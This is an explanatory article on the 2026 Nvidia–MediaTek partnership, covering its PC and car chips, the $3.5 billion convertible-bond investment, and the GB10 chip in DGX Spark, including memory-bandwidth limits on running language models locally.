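# Local AI computing and automotive parts of the 2026 Nvidia–MediaTek partnership

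## Nvidia, MediaTek and the chips they build together

Nvidia, an American chip designer, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese one, jointly develop processors for personal computers and cars. Nvidia contributes graphics processors and AI software, and MediaTek contributes much of the rest of the chip. Their joint products are GB10, the chip inside Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop computer for AI developers; RTX Spark, a chip family for Windows PCs; and the versions of MediaTek's Dimensity Auto car chips that carry Nvidia graphics. On August 31, the companies announced that they would widen the collaboration, which now spans data centers, cars and "local AI computing", or running AI models on a machine the user owns (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia also invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek's convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares.

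### The two companies

Nvidia made its name with graphics cards for PC games, but processors for AI data centers are now nearly its whole business. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, lists the remaining $8.2 billion as "Edge Computing". PCs and cars must therefore account for at most about 7% of Nvidia's sales. Edge Computing revenue grew 42% in a year, but its share of sales is shrinking because data-center revenue grew 110%. Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026) says Nvidia's consumer devices feel like "more of a side project".

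Nvidia owes much of its position to software. Programmers use its processors through CUDA, a platform for general-purpose computing on graphics chips, and libraries such as TensorRT, which prepares trained AI models to run quickly. Nvidia's RTX brand of graphics technology includes ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light in a scene, and DLSS, which uses AI to produce a sharper or smoother image than the chip could draw directly in the same time.

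Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, the founder who spoke for it at each of the joint announcements from 2021 on, had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive on November 12, 2026 and will serve until the company names a permanent successor, as Scribner (2026) reported in *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO*.

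MediaTek designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Its 2025 revenue was a company record of $19.1 billion, about what Nvidia now takes in every fifteen days. On a call with investors in February, MediaTek (2026) gave a partial breakdown. Phone chips brought in more than $10 billion, and connectivity, which includes Wi-Fi chips and 5G modems, brought in more than $3 billion. Computing, which includes tablets and Chromebooks (laptops that run Google's ChromeOS) as well as GB10, grew by more than 80% but reached only $1 billion. In his prepared remarks, chief executive Rick Tsai said he expected significant growth from cars in 2026 but gave no revenue figure for them.

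The company's other asset is volume. At a presentation in New York, MediaTek said that it produces more than 2 billion devices a year and has had the largest share of smartphone chip shipments since the third quarter of 2020 (Peddie and Maher, 2026, *MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure*). Its engineers have also had to work within the tight power and space limits of phones, and that experience matters most for a thin laptop.

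### Processors and memory

A central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and ordinary programs. It has relatively few, powerful cores, each able to switch quickly between different kinds of work. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Games need this to calculate the color of millions of pixels. Neural networks need it because they consist largely of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time.

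In a conventional gaming PC, the CPU and GPU are separate chips with separate memory. A system-on-chip (SoC) combines them in one chip or package, along with the memory controller and the connections to screens, storage and other parts. The package may contain several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, with fast links between them. Chiplets make it practical for two companies to design a processor together, so Nvidia can design the GPU chiplet and MediaTek the one that holds the CPU.

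An SoC can also have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU share. On a conventional PC with 64 gigabytes (GB) of main memory and a 16 GB graphics card, an AI model larger than 16 GB does not fit on the card. The computer must keep part of the model in main memory and either move data across a slower connection or leave some of the work to the CPU. With unified memory, the GPU can use most of the pool directly. The drawback is usually speed, because the low-power memory in such machines has less bandwidth than the memory on a good graphics card. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers data, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

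### How a language model uses the hardware

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The memory that the parameters occupy follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kamel (2025) noted in *MediaTek Deepens Collaboration With NVIDIA To Power Next-Gen AI Infrastructure* that DGX Spark's design allows for models of up to 200 billion parameters. A desktop machine can reach that size only with heavy compression. That many parameters take up 400 GB at 16 bits each, a common precision for language models, but 100 GB at four bits, so number formats matter a lot for local machines.

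FP4 is a four-bit format of this kind. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scaling factor with each block, which adds slightly to the total size. Rounding the parameters this way loses some precision, but it shrinks the model to about a quarter of its 16-bit size, and a GPU with circuits for FP4 can do more calculations per second. The record of the conversation so far also takes up memory, and it grows with the length of the text.

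Running the model has two phases, and different parts of the hardware limit them.

The model reads the prompt in a phase called prefill. All the tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process many at once and reuse each parameter it fetches from memory many times. The speed of arithmetic is usually the limit. Prefill takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 60 billion parameters would therefore need about 1.2 quadrillion operations to read a prompt of 10,000 tokens. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would take about 12 seconds before the first word of the answer appeared.

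Then comes decoding, in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the GPU cannot work on the whole answer at once. For every token it must read the parameters from memory again, and memory bandwidth becomes the main limit:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The same 60-billion-parameter model occupies about 30 GB in FP4. A machine with a bandwidth of 300 GB/s can generate at most ten tokens a second with it, however fast the GPU does arithmetic. A data center can produce more tokens in total by serving many users together, since each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user, but a personal computer usually has only one user.

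A "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 6 billion of its 60 billion, the GPU would read 3 GB per token and the upper limit on speed would rise to 100 tokens a second. The whole model would still have to fit in memory. Machines with a large memory and moderate bandwidth are therefore well suited to such models, but much less suited to large models that use every parameter. The advertised number of AI operations per second is a guide to how soon an answer begins, but a poor guide to how fast the rest arrives.

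### Why each company wants the other

Besides Nvidia's GPU, a laptop or a car's computer needs a CPU, a memory controller, wireless connections and power management, and in a laptop all of these must work on a battery. Nvidia can design CPUs. In April 2021 it announced Grace, a data-center CPU that uses the Arm instruction set, the basic command language of nearly all phone processors, as Merritt wrote in *NVIDIA Gives Arm a Second Shot of Acceleration*. But MediaTek's phone chips, unlike server processors, have to spend hours nearly idle on a battery. In the companies' joint work on PCs, MediaTek supplies expertise in CPUs, memory, connectivity and power management, according to Peddie and Maher, while Nvidia supplies the graphics and AI technology.

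Data centers bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, which is probably another reason not to move its own engineers to the less profitable details of a laptop chip if a partner already employs people who do that work. Huang gave a broader reason in August 2026, saying the partnership would take Nvidia's computing "to new markets".

MediaTek gets more than half its revenue from phones. On the February 2026 call, it predicted that rising memory costs would hurt demand for smartphones and that its own phone revenue would fall significantly in the first quarter. TechInsights' *Company Earnings* had already linked the partnership with Nvidia to a strategy of reducing MediaTek's dependence on phones in a review of the company's 2024 results.

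A phone-chip company that wants to sell premium PC processors faces a software problem, because game studios test their games on established graphics chips and AI developers write much of their software for CUDA. MediaTek could design a larger GPU of its own and still lack that support. Putting Nvidia's GPU in the package also gives it Nvidia's drivers and developer tools. According to MediaTek's own description in Washinmura's *MediaTek Partners with NVIDIA to Launch RTX Spark, Entering Windows Market* (2026), MediaTek supplies fast CPUs, communications and power efficiency, and Nvidia supplies RTX and its AI platform.

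Both companies also work with other partners. Nvidia has invested $5 billion in Intel to develop chips for data centers and PCs, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. MediaTek is developing driver-assistance chips with the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, although Nvidia sells its own computer for that purpose, DRIVE AGX.

### From PC chipsets to cars

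Nvidia's and MediaTek's businesses first overlapped in PC chipsets, the companion chips that once connected a CPU to memory, disks and other devices. *Nvidia, MediaTek deepen 20-year chip ties* (Chen, 2026) traces the overlap to two Taiwanese firms, ALi and ULi. ALi announced on January 6, 2003 that it would turn its chipset division into a subsidiary, which became ULi (Chou and Wang, *ALi sets up chipset subsidiary, UMC said to be a likely partner*). In June 2004 MediaTek bought 19% of ALi and replaced Acer as its largest shareholder (Lu, *MediaTek buys 19% of ALi for NT$555 million*). Ming-Kai Tsai chaired both MediaTek and ALi until he gave up the ALi post in 2008, DIGITIMES reported.

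NVIDIA (2005) announced on December 14 that it had agreed to buy ULi. It completed the purchase on February 21, 2006, according to the company release that Usiello (2006) reproduced in *nVIDIA, completata l'acquisizione di ULi Electronics*. MediaTek thus held a large stake in the firm that ULi had come from. "20-year chip ties" is a generous name for this corporate connection, since the deals produced no jointly designed chip.

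Fifteen years later, NVIDIA (2021) announced on April 12 that it was working with MediaTek on a reference platform, a model design for manufacturers to adapt, for laptops with an Arm CPU and an RTX GPU. Huang said in his keynote that the combination would make "excellent PCs and notebooks", as Digital Trends' *Nvidia to bring GeForce RTX graphics to ARM-based Chromebooks and Linux PCs* reported. The platform supported Linux and Chromium, the open-source base of ChromeOS, but the announcement did not list Windows, which most PC games require.

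At the 2021 Game Developers Conference, Nvidia ran *Wolfenstein: Youngblood* with ray-traced reflections and DLSS on an eight-core MediaTek CPU and an Nvidia RTX 3060, according to PC Gamer's *The Nvidia Arm race* (2021). The demonstration showed that Nvidia's graphics software could work with a MediaTek processor. It did not yet involve a shared chip, because the RTX 3060 is a separate GPU with its own memory. In August 2026, the companies listed GB10, RTX Spark and Dimensity Auto as their past work, but no laptop from 2021.

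MediaTek (2023) turned to cars next, announcing on May 29 that it would put an Nvidia GPU chiplet into its Dimensity Auto platform. Tsai and Huang presented the agreement together at Computex, the annual computer fair in Taipei. IHS Markit's *MediaTek and Nvidia partner to provide full-scale product roadmap to automotive industry* reports that Tsai wanted to offer carmakers "a global one-stop shop". It also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the market for chips for car entertainment systems and instrument displays would reach $12 billion in 2023.

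In a May 18 release from NVIDIA (2025), Tsai said that the collaboration "began in the automotive segment". The laptop project actually came first, and Tsai had praised it in Nvidia's 2021 announcement. His version makes sense if he meant the work that lasted, since the car agreement put an Nvidia GPU and a MediaTek processor into one package, and the two companies still build on it.

### Joint products since 2025

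- **March 2025:** Nvidia announces DGX Spark with the GB10 chip, by Kamel's account.
- **August to October 2025:** NVIDIA begins shipping DGX Spark.
- **June 1, 2026:** Nvidia's announcement of RTX Spark appears in Ars Technica.
- **Early June 2026:** MediaTek and Foxtron, the electric-car subsidiary of Foxconn, have an agreement to use the Dimensity AX C-X1 cockpit chip, according to VOI's *MediaTek, Foxtron, and NVIDIA Partner to Prepare Dimensity AX C-X1 Chipset*.
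- **August 31, 2026:** Nvidia and MediaTek commit themselves to further generations of their PC and car chips.
- **October 2026:** RTX Spark computers go on sale.

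## What the August 31 announcement commits the companies to

Nvidia and MediaTek made two main promises about PCs and cars on August 31. They "will continue to collaborate on multiple generations" of RTX Spark and DGX Spark chips, and they "will continue developing platforms" for software-defined vehicles, cars whose functions depend mainly on software that the maker can update after the sale. The companies gave no product names, dates or quantities for either promise. They were much more specific about data centers, where MediaTek also expects to earn far more money.

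### The wording on PCs and cars

The joint release, which NVIDIA published on its investor site, contains promises, general aims, and descriptions of chips the companies had already announced. The table sorts the release's statements on PCs and cars.

| Part | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| PCs | The companies "will continue to collaborate on multiple generations" of RTX Spark and DGX Spark chips, which combine Nvidia GPUs with MediaTek SoCs | Promise |
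| PCs | MediaTek worked with Nvidia on GB10, the chip in DGX Spark | Existing product |
| PCs | The companies "have extended" their collaboration with RTX Spark | Existing product |
| PCs | They are collaborating "to advance local AI computing" | Aim |
| Cars | They "will continue developing platforms" for AI-powered, software-defined vehicles | Promise |
| Cars | They "continue to build on this foundation across future generations" | Promise |
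| Cars | Dimensity Auto platforms contain Nvidia AI technology and RTX graphics for the cockpit, and can work alongside DRIVE AGX | Existing product |
| Cars | They are collaborating "across multiple generations" to advance such vehicles | Aim |
| Cars | They are creating "a scalable architecture" for increasingly intelligent vehicles | Aim |

Some of these classifications are debatable. RTX Spark counts as an existing product because Nvidia had announced it in June, but computers with the chip did not go on sale until October. The second car promise is in the present tense and could be read as an aim. The statement about DRIVE AGX, Nvidia's computer for automated driving, describes what carmakers can do with the two products, not a plan to sell them together.

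For PCs, the new element is the explicit plan for more than one generation of chips. This helps companies that have to invest in the platform before it has many users. A software company that adapts its program to RTX Spark, or a laptop maker that designs a case and cooling system around it, recovers the cost more easily if a second chip follows.

It is unclear how many generations the companies have in mind. "Multiple" means at least two, but the English text doesn't say whether the present chips count as the first, so a single successor could be enough. The Chinese wording is firmer. 林 (2026), in *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes the companies as developing "several future generations". Chang and Kao's *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* (2026), published by the national news agency CNA, also refers to "future generations".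 The companies probably meant future chips only.

The car promise is looser because it concerns "platforms", which can mean a chip, a circuit board, software or all of them, and the main promise does not name Dimensity Auto. It is also less new, since MediaTek had already promised the car industry a "full-scale product roadmap" in the headline of its 2023 announcement.

The companies did not name a successor to any of the chips or give launch dates, production volumes or prices. They also did not name a carmaker, although MediaTek already had an agreement with Foxtron. They may have withheld some of this information for commercial reasons, since RTX Spark computers were still weeks from going on sale and details of a better chip would have given buyers a reason to wait.

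Neither company promised to work only with the other. Nvidia can still sell PC chips that it develops with Intel, and MediaTek can continue its driver-assistance work with DENSO. The way the two companies divide the work could also change. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* that Nvidia had not detailed MediaTek's exact role in the future Spark chips. She took the current chips as a clue, since MediaTek helped develop their CPUs and some other components, including RTX Spark's memory controller.

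### What the disclaimers mean

MediaTek added a notice to the release saying it "makes no representation, warranty, or assurance" that the collaboration will achieve its objectives, milestones or results. It also said the release contains no revenue or earnings forecast as defined by Taiwanese law. The risks it listed include competing products, customers accepting its designs late, too little manufacturing capacity and trouble increasing production of new chips.

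In its notice, Nvidia invokes the "safe harbor" of US securities law, which protects a listed company from some investor lawsuits over failed predictions if it labeled them as forward-looking and warned of what could go wrong. Nvidia also says it has no duty to update the statements unless the law requires it.

Companies attach such language to most announcements about the future, so it is not evidence that MediaTek doubts the plan. The notice applies equally to the data-center, PC and car parts. It also has little bearing on what the companies owe each other, since a warning to investors would not cancel a contract between them. The release does not describe any contract, so the companies may or may not have signed one that sets delivery dates and penalties for PCs and cars.

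The notices matter more to outsiders. If a second RTX Spark never appears, a shareholder or a laptop maker will find it hard to treat the release as a guarantee. The companies could also change their plans long before anyone else heard.

### The data-center part

NVLink Fusion is Nvidia's program for connecting other companies' data-center chips to its own systems. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, increasingly design their own AI processors, partly to depend less on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia calls these processors XPUs. A customer can now bring an XPU design to MediaTek and combine it with parts that Nvidia has already tested. One is a chiplet that connects the XPU to NVLink, the network that joins the processors in a rack. Deutscher says NVLink can move data more than ten times faster than a standard implementation of PCIe 6.0, a common connection between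 computer components. A second part, NVLink-C2C, links the XPU to a CPU. A third, NVHBM, moves the memory controller from the processor to the memory chips, which leaves more of the processor's area for calculation. MediaTek and the customer adapt the connections, memory and packaging to the customer's work, and the finished chip fits into Nvidia's racks.

The PC and car parts of the release have no comparable list of components or steps. They do share NVLink-C2C, which also joins the CPU to the GPU in GB10. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* reported that MediaTek was also adopting NVLink Fusion for local AI systems and cars. The release does not support that, because it offers the platform only to cloud companies and developers of AI models.

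The companies gave more detail about NVLink Fusion than about a successor to RTX Spark, partly because the audiences differ. NVLink Fusion is a service for companies that want to build a chip, and they need to know what they would get. Nvidia and MediaTek can plan an RTX Spark successor in private because customers don't choose its design. Even for data centers, the companies did not name a customer or give a price or start date.

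MediaTek's financing plans suggest that it expects growth from data centers. On July 31, a month before the announcement, its board approved a $5 billion financing budget. Reuters' *MediaTek plans $5 billion financing for AI data-center chips* (2026) described the budget as support for long-term growth, including the company's expansion into custom AI chips. HotHardware, a technology news site, quoted Tsai as wanting to "capitalize on massive data center opportunities". Digital Citizen's *MediaTek Sets Aside $5 Billion* lists the intended uses as manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging, chip production and larger systems for data-center customers.

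On the same day, MediaTek raised its estimate of the 2027 market for custom AI chips to $80 billion and its target share from 10–15% to 15–20%. The new target share would be worth $12 billion to $16 billion. The company has reason to move quickly because its mobile-chip revenue fell 20% from a year earlier in the second quarter, according to *联发科50亿美元融资 抢占AI数据中心芯片市场* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

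The forecasts have risen since then. In July and again at its New York presentation in October, MediaTek forecast data-center revenue of at least $2 billion for 2026. By November 30 it had begun shipping its first custom AI chip and expected $2.5 billion from it in the fourth quarter alone, as reported in 钛媒体's *联发科拟筹集14亿美元贷款，配合多家科技大厂自行开发AI芯片的需求*. For 2027 it now expects about $16 billion, the top of its earlier range. That would equal 84% of its total revenue in 2025 and sixteen times what it earned that year from computing, the category that includes GB10.

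Little of this money can come from the August agreement. A chip that entered production in the fourth quarter of 2026 must have had a finished design well before then, and MediaTek does not plan to produce its second custom chip until 2028. Peddie and Maher describe another option for customers, in which MediaTek takes responsibility for the whole accelerator instead of building on NVLink Fusion. The Nvidia partnership adds to what MediaTek can offer in a business that was already growing.

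### The $3.5 billion in convertible bonds

The law firm memo *The State of the Convertible Bond Market*, from Cleary Gottlieb, compares a convertible bond to ordinary debt plus an option to buy shares. The bond has a fixed repayment date, but until then the holder may swap it for a set number of shares. The conversion price, which is the price per share in that swap, is normally above the market price when the bond is sold. Investors accept a low interest rate because they may profit if the shares rise.

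MediaTek sold $3.9 billion of these bonds. Its filing with the Taiwanese stock exchange, as 林 reported it, set the conversion price at NT$4,513.75 (New Taiwan dollars), 15% above the August 31 closing price of NT$3,925. The bonds pay no interest and are unsecured, meaning no particular assets back them. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026) puts Nvidia's purchase at 17,500 units, which works out at $200,000 each. The bonds run from September 8, 2026 to September 8, 2031, and holders can convert them from three months after the issue, according to 황's *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고* (2026). Nvidia is therefore still only a lender in early December 2026.

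If MediaTek's shares are below the conversion price in 2031, Nvidia can ask for its $3.5 billion back. Weiss Ratings' *How AI Companies Borrow Billions at 0% Interest* notes that MediaTek issued the bonds at face value and promised a yield of 0% on those it repays at maturity, so Nvidia would have earned nothing in five years. If the shares are 20% above the conversion price, Nvidia can convert the bonds into shares worth about 20% more than it lent, ignoring exchange-rate changes. MediaTek's shares rose by the daily limit of 10% on September 1, to NT$4,315, and would have to rise about another 5% to reach the conversion price.

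The sum is large for MediaTek but small for Nvidia, which takes in that much revenue in less than three days. If MediaTek repays the loan, the main cost to Nvidia is the interest it could have earned elsewhere. At 4%, that would be $140 million a year. The investment also would not give Nvidia control of MediaTek. Converting all the bonds at the initial price would dilute existing shareholders by at most 1.67%, according to TrendForce, and Nvidia's bonds would account for about 1.5 percentage points of that.

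Alphabet (Google's parent company) and international institutional investors bought the rest, about $400 million in total. MediaTek did not disclose how much Alphabet bought. Chang and Kao call the offering the largest of its kind by a Taiwanese company.

MediaTek will use the bond proceeds to buy materials in foreign currency, according to 趙 (2026), in *輝達豪砸1100億「投資聯發科」 3大領域將深度合作*, an account of the announcement on the Taiwanese site ETtoday. It has not reserved any of the money for PCs or cars, though some of the materials could well go into chips for them. MediaTek explained the investors' interest by pointing to its move from custom AI chips into rack-sized computing systems. It did not mention RTX Spark or Dimensity Auto as a reason to buy the bonds.

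It is also uncertain whether Nvidia attached conditions to its investment. In *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI*, Patrizio (2026) writes that Nvidia is buying the bonds and MediaTek is adopting NVLink Fusion "in return". The companies mention the investment alongside the adoption of NVLink Fusion, but wrote only that Nvidia "has also invested". Even if there was an exchange, the one Patrizio describes concerns data centers.

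Rooprai (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds* that the investment could also add to investors' worries about circular financing. In circular financing, a supplier funds companies that then buy its products, which makes demand look stronger than it otherwise would. Nvidia has financed a number of businesses that build on its technology. The concern applies most directly to MediaTek's data-center work, which will now use Nvidia's components. It applies less to RTX Spark, whose success depends on people buying laptops.

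### How analysts and the press read the deal

Most commentators treated the announcement as a data-center deal. Rooprai covered future PC chips and cars in one sentence. Yuanta, a Taiwanese securities firm, considered NVLink Fusion the most important part, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration*. Jon Peddie, who runs a graphics industry research firm, agreed in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek* (Peddie, 2026) that the money matters less than MediaTek's adoption of the platform. He gave most weight to Nvidia's answer to a question about whether custom chips would compete with its own GPUs: "We think of ourselves as an infrastructure provider, not a chip builder."

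According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia cannot stop its largest customers from designing their own processors, so it wants those processors to run on its network, next to its CPUs and in its racks. Patrizio adds that this helps lock customers in, because NVLink Fusion will not connect to AMD's processors.

The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, expects the partnership to evolve from "NVIDIA GPUs + MediaTek SoCs" to Nvidia's AI platforms with custom processors by MediaTek. This matters for the PC work because the first description fits the Spark chips exactly. On this view, the partnership is moving away from them, although the companies have just promised more.

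Nvidia's deal with Marvell, a rival of MediaTek in custom chips, supports the data-center reading. In March 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of Marvell's shares as part of a partnership that also centers on NVLink Fusion. Nvidia evidently makes investments of this size for data-center connections, so PCs and cars aren't needed to explain its investment in MediaTek.

The local AI computing and automotive parts still have substance. Yuanta also expects the closer relationship to speed up MediaTek's move into AI computing on devices and in cars. IEEE ComSoc credits MediaTek with a stronger reach into cars and devices than Marvell, which may help explain why Nvidia wanted both partners. As Peddie noted, the PC and car work had already produced chips, while the NVLink Fusion agreement was new.

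MediaTek returned to all three areas in New York in October. It gave revenue targets for data centers, and for PCs it showed the part of RTX Spark that it had built, a piece of silicon with the CPU, the memory connections and the links to other components. In November, *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion* (Liu, 2026), in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, still interpreted the bond purchases by Nvidia and Alphabet as a sign of confidence in a company that wants to lead in AI worldwide.

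## GB10 and DGX Spark: the first computer chip built by both companies

DGX Spark, the desktop computer that contains GB10, is 15 centimeters square. It can hold language models far too large for an ordinary graphics card, but its memory bandwidth limits how fast they run.

### From Project DIGITS to DGX Spark

Huang presented GB10 on January 6, 2025, at the end of his keynote at CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas. Liu and Shen (2025) reported in DIGITIMES that both companies had kept the chip secret, and that many people in the industry had dismissed rumors of an AI PC announcement because they saw little activity among PC suppliers. But the design was already well advanced, since MediaTek's piece of silicon is dated August 28, 2024, according to TechInsights' *Technical Report* on a chip from a retail machine.

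NVIDIA (2025) called the computer Project DIGITS and promised it for May at prices from $3,000. On March 18, NVIDIA (2025) renamed it DGX Spark and opened reservations, but Nvidia delivered none by the end of May. In August, an attendee at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, asked when his preorder would arrive. The question amused the audience, and Nvidia still gave no date, according to heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor*.

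heise online's *Mini-PCs* reported that sales began on October 15, five months late. Nvidia's own version, the Founders Edition, cost $4,000 with 4 terabytes of storage before its price rose. NVIDIA (2025) listed Acer, ASUS, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI as makers of their own versions. These companies receive finished circuit boards from Nvidia, so their machines differ mainly in case, cooling and storage.

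Nvidia gave no official reason for the delay at the time, and two accounts of the chip's development conflict. Heise online's anonymous sources blamed faults in the first version. They said its display controller could produce only one screen resolution, so the engineers had to correct the design and order new masks, the stencils that transfer a chip's pattern onto silicon. That typically takes months, which would explain the five-month delay. But ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), a report on the conference talk, says the first version, A0, worked without any such correction. The package in TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* has a name ending in "A1", which chip companies often use for a first correction. This is weak evidence for the anonymous account, because a package name need not follow the version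 of the silicon inside.

Nvidia aims DGX Spark at AI developers, researchers, data scientists and students. Developers can test a model at their desk, fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and then move the work to a data center that uses the same Nvidia software. ServeTheHome calls DGX Spark a "gateway device" for this reason. The review *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points* also describes it as a tool for people whose code will eventually run on Nvidia servers that cost half a million dollars each.

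The IceCube Neutrino Observatory runs AI models on DGX Sparks at the South Pole, where power and network capacity are scarce. By 2026, NVIDIA was marketing the machine as a "Desktop Agent Computer" for AI programs that carry out tasks on their own around the clock.

### MediaTek's half and Nvidia's half

GB10 contains two chiplets, or dies. In its Hot Chips slides, NVIDIA (2025) calls MediaTek's die the S-dielet and its own the G-dielet. TSMC manufactures both with a 3-nanometer process and mounts them side by side in one package. The division looks like this:

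| | MediaTek's die | Nvidia's die |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 20 Arm CPU cores: 10 Cortex-X925 and 10 Cortex-A725 | Blackwell GPU with 6,144 cores |
| Shared caches | 8 MB and 16 MB for the two groups of CPU cores; 16 MB for the whole chip | 24 MB for the GPU |
| Memory | Controller for 128 GB of shared memory at 273 GB/s | None of its own |
| Other functions | Storage, network, USB and display connections; security; power management | Video encoding and decoding |
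| Peak AI speed | – | About 1 petaflop at FP4 |

The whole chip may draw up to 140 watts (W), which the CPU and GPU divide according to the load.

MediaTek used ready-made CPU core designs from Arm: the fast X925 and the small, efficient A725. It configured and connected the cores and built the rest of the die around them. The cores form two groups, each with five X925s and five A725s. Nvidia's slides list each group as having 16 MB of L3 cache, fast on-chip memory that holds recently used data. But the hardware site Chips and Cheese found only 8 MB in one group when it tested the chip for *Inside Nvidia GB10's Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side*. It suspects that the designers wanted to save space.

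The GB10's Nvidia GPU has as many cores as the RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card. But the card has twice as much L2 cache, and its 12 GB of memory delivers 672 GB/s to its GPU alone, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* points out.

A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which software sets two of every four parameters to zero so that the GPU can skip them. Few programs can use sparsity. Without it, the peak is about 500 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), and it is lower still in number formats with more bits. Tom's Hardware calls the petaflop figure "mostly marketing".

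The two companies' work overlapped on MediaTek's die. MediaTek had to include some of Nvidia's circuits in it, including the display controller and one end of the link to the GPU. Nvidia also relied on MediaTek for the memory controller. A poor one would have limited the GPU's performance, so Nvidia simulated the GPU's memory traffic in detail for MediaTek's design. The engineers also ran both companies' hardware and software together on emulators, machines that imitate a chip before it is manufactured.

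### How the two dies share memory

NVLink-C2C carries data between the dies. The GPU first checks its own 24 MB cache. If the data isn't there, the request crosses the link to MediaTek's die, where the memory controller fetches the data and sends it back across the link. The link can carry about 600 GB/s. Even if that figure counts both directions, 300 GB/s each way is more than the memory can supply, so the link should not slow the GPU down.

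The memory's own speed follows from two numbers. Its connection is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, wide, and Chips and Cheese found that it makes 8,533 million transfers a second:

32 bytes × 8,533 million per second ≈ 273 GB/s

The Hot Chips slides list memory bandwidth of about 301 GB/s, based on 9,400 million transfers per second. Nvidia evidently chose a lower memory speed for the DGX Spark.

The memory is also coherent, which means the hardware keeps the two processors' copies of data consistent. If the CPU changes a value, the GPU does not keep using an old copy from its cache. Programs can therefore pass data between the processors without copying it.

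Because the CPU and GPU share memory, heavy GPU use can also slow the CPU. Chips and Cheese found that a CPU core waited 113 nanoseconds for data from memory on an idle system and more than 351 nanoseconds when the GPU was reading 231 GB/s. *Ripple* (2026), a paper on robots and similar systems that must react on time, reports that GB10 has no direct way to reserve bandwidth for either processor. Nvidia's October 2026 update introduced a Linux kernel that supports partitioning memory resources, but *Ripple*, from November, describes firmware that does not enable Arm's version of the feature.

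Models can't use all of the 128 GB, because the operating system uses some and the machine reserves 2 GB for the display by default.

### Why Nvidia calls the CPU "Grace"

In August 2026, Nvidia still described GB10 as a Blackwell GPU and a "Grace CPU". Nvidia's data-center CPU is also called Grace, but it is a different processor. It has 72 Neoverse V2 cores, which Arm designed for servers, as *NVIDIA Opens Reservations for the DGX Spark "Project DIGITS" Desktop Supercomputer* (2025) notes in its description of a larger desktop machine. GB10's Cortex cores come from the range that Arm designs for phones and PCs.

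The name seems to refer to how the chip is programmed. The Hot Chips slides list the "Grace-Blackwell programming model" among the things GB10 inherits from the data center. GB10 and its data center counterpart both have an Arm CPU and a Blackwell GPU that share data coherently over NVLink-C2C, and both run Nvidia's CUDA software. A program written for one should run on the other with few changes, which matters more to a developer than the type of core. The name surely helps with marketing too.

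However, Nvidia's large data-center systems are much faster. Each GPU in them has up to 288 GB of its own memory with a bandwidth of up to 8,000 GB/s, about 29 times GB10's. A developer can use DGX Spark to check whether a program works on Nvidia's platform, but will learn little about how fast it will run on those systems.

### What fits and how fast it runs

A model with 120 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 60 GB, so it fits easily. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, takes up slightly more, 65 GB, because the format adds scaling factors and some layers use 16 bits. A model with the stated maximum of 200 billion parameters would leave much less room for long conversations.

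Memory bandwidth then sets the ceiling on speed. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes up 35 GB if it has 70 billion parameters at four bits:

273 GB/s ÷ 35 GB per token ≈ 8 tokens per second

The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b activates only about 5 billion of its parameters per token, or 2.5 GB:

273 GB/s ÷ 2.5 GB per token ≈ 109 tokens per second

So the model with more parameters has a ceiling 14 times as high.

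Tests confirm the pattern, although every result is below its ceiling. The maker of Ollama, a program for running models locally, measured both four-bit models in *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025). A user on Nvidia's forum reported a higher result for gpt-oss-120b in *Inference best results on Spark*. The eight-bit result comes from LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025). The result for Mistral 7B, a small dense model, comes from *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026).

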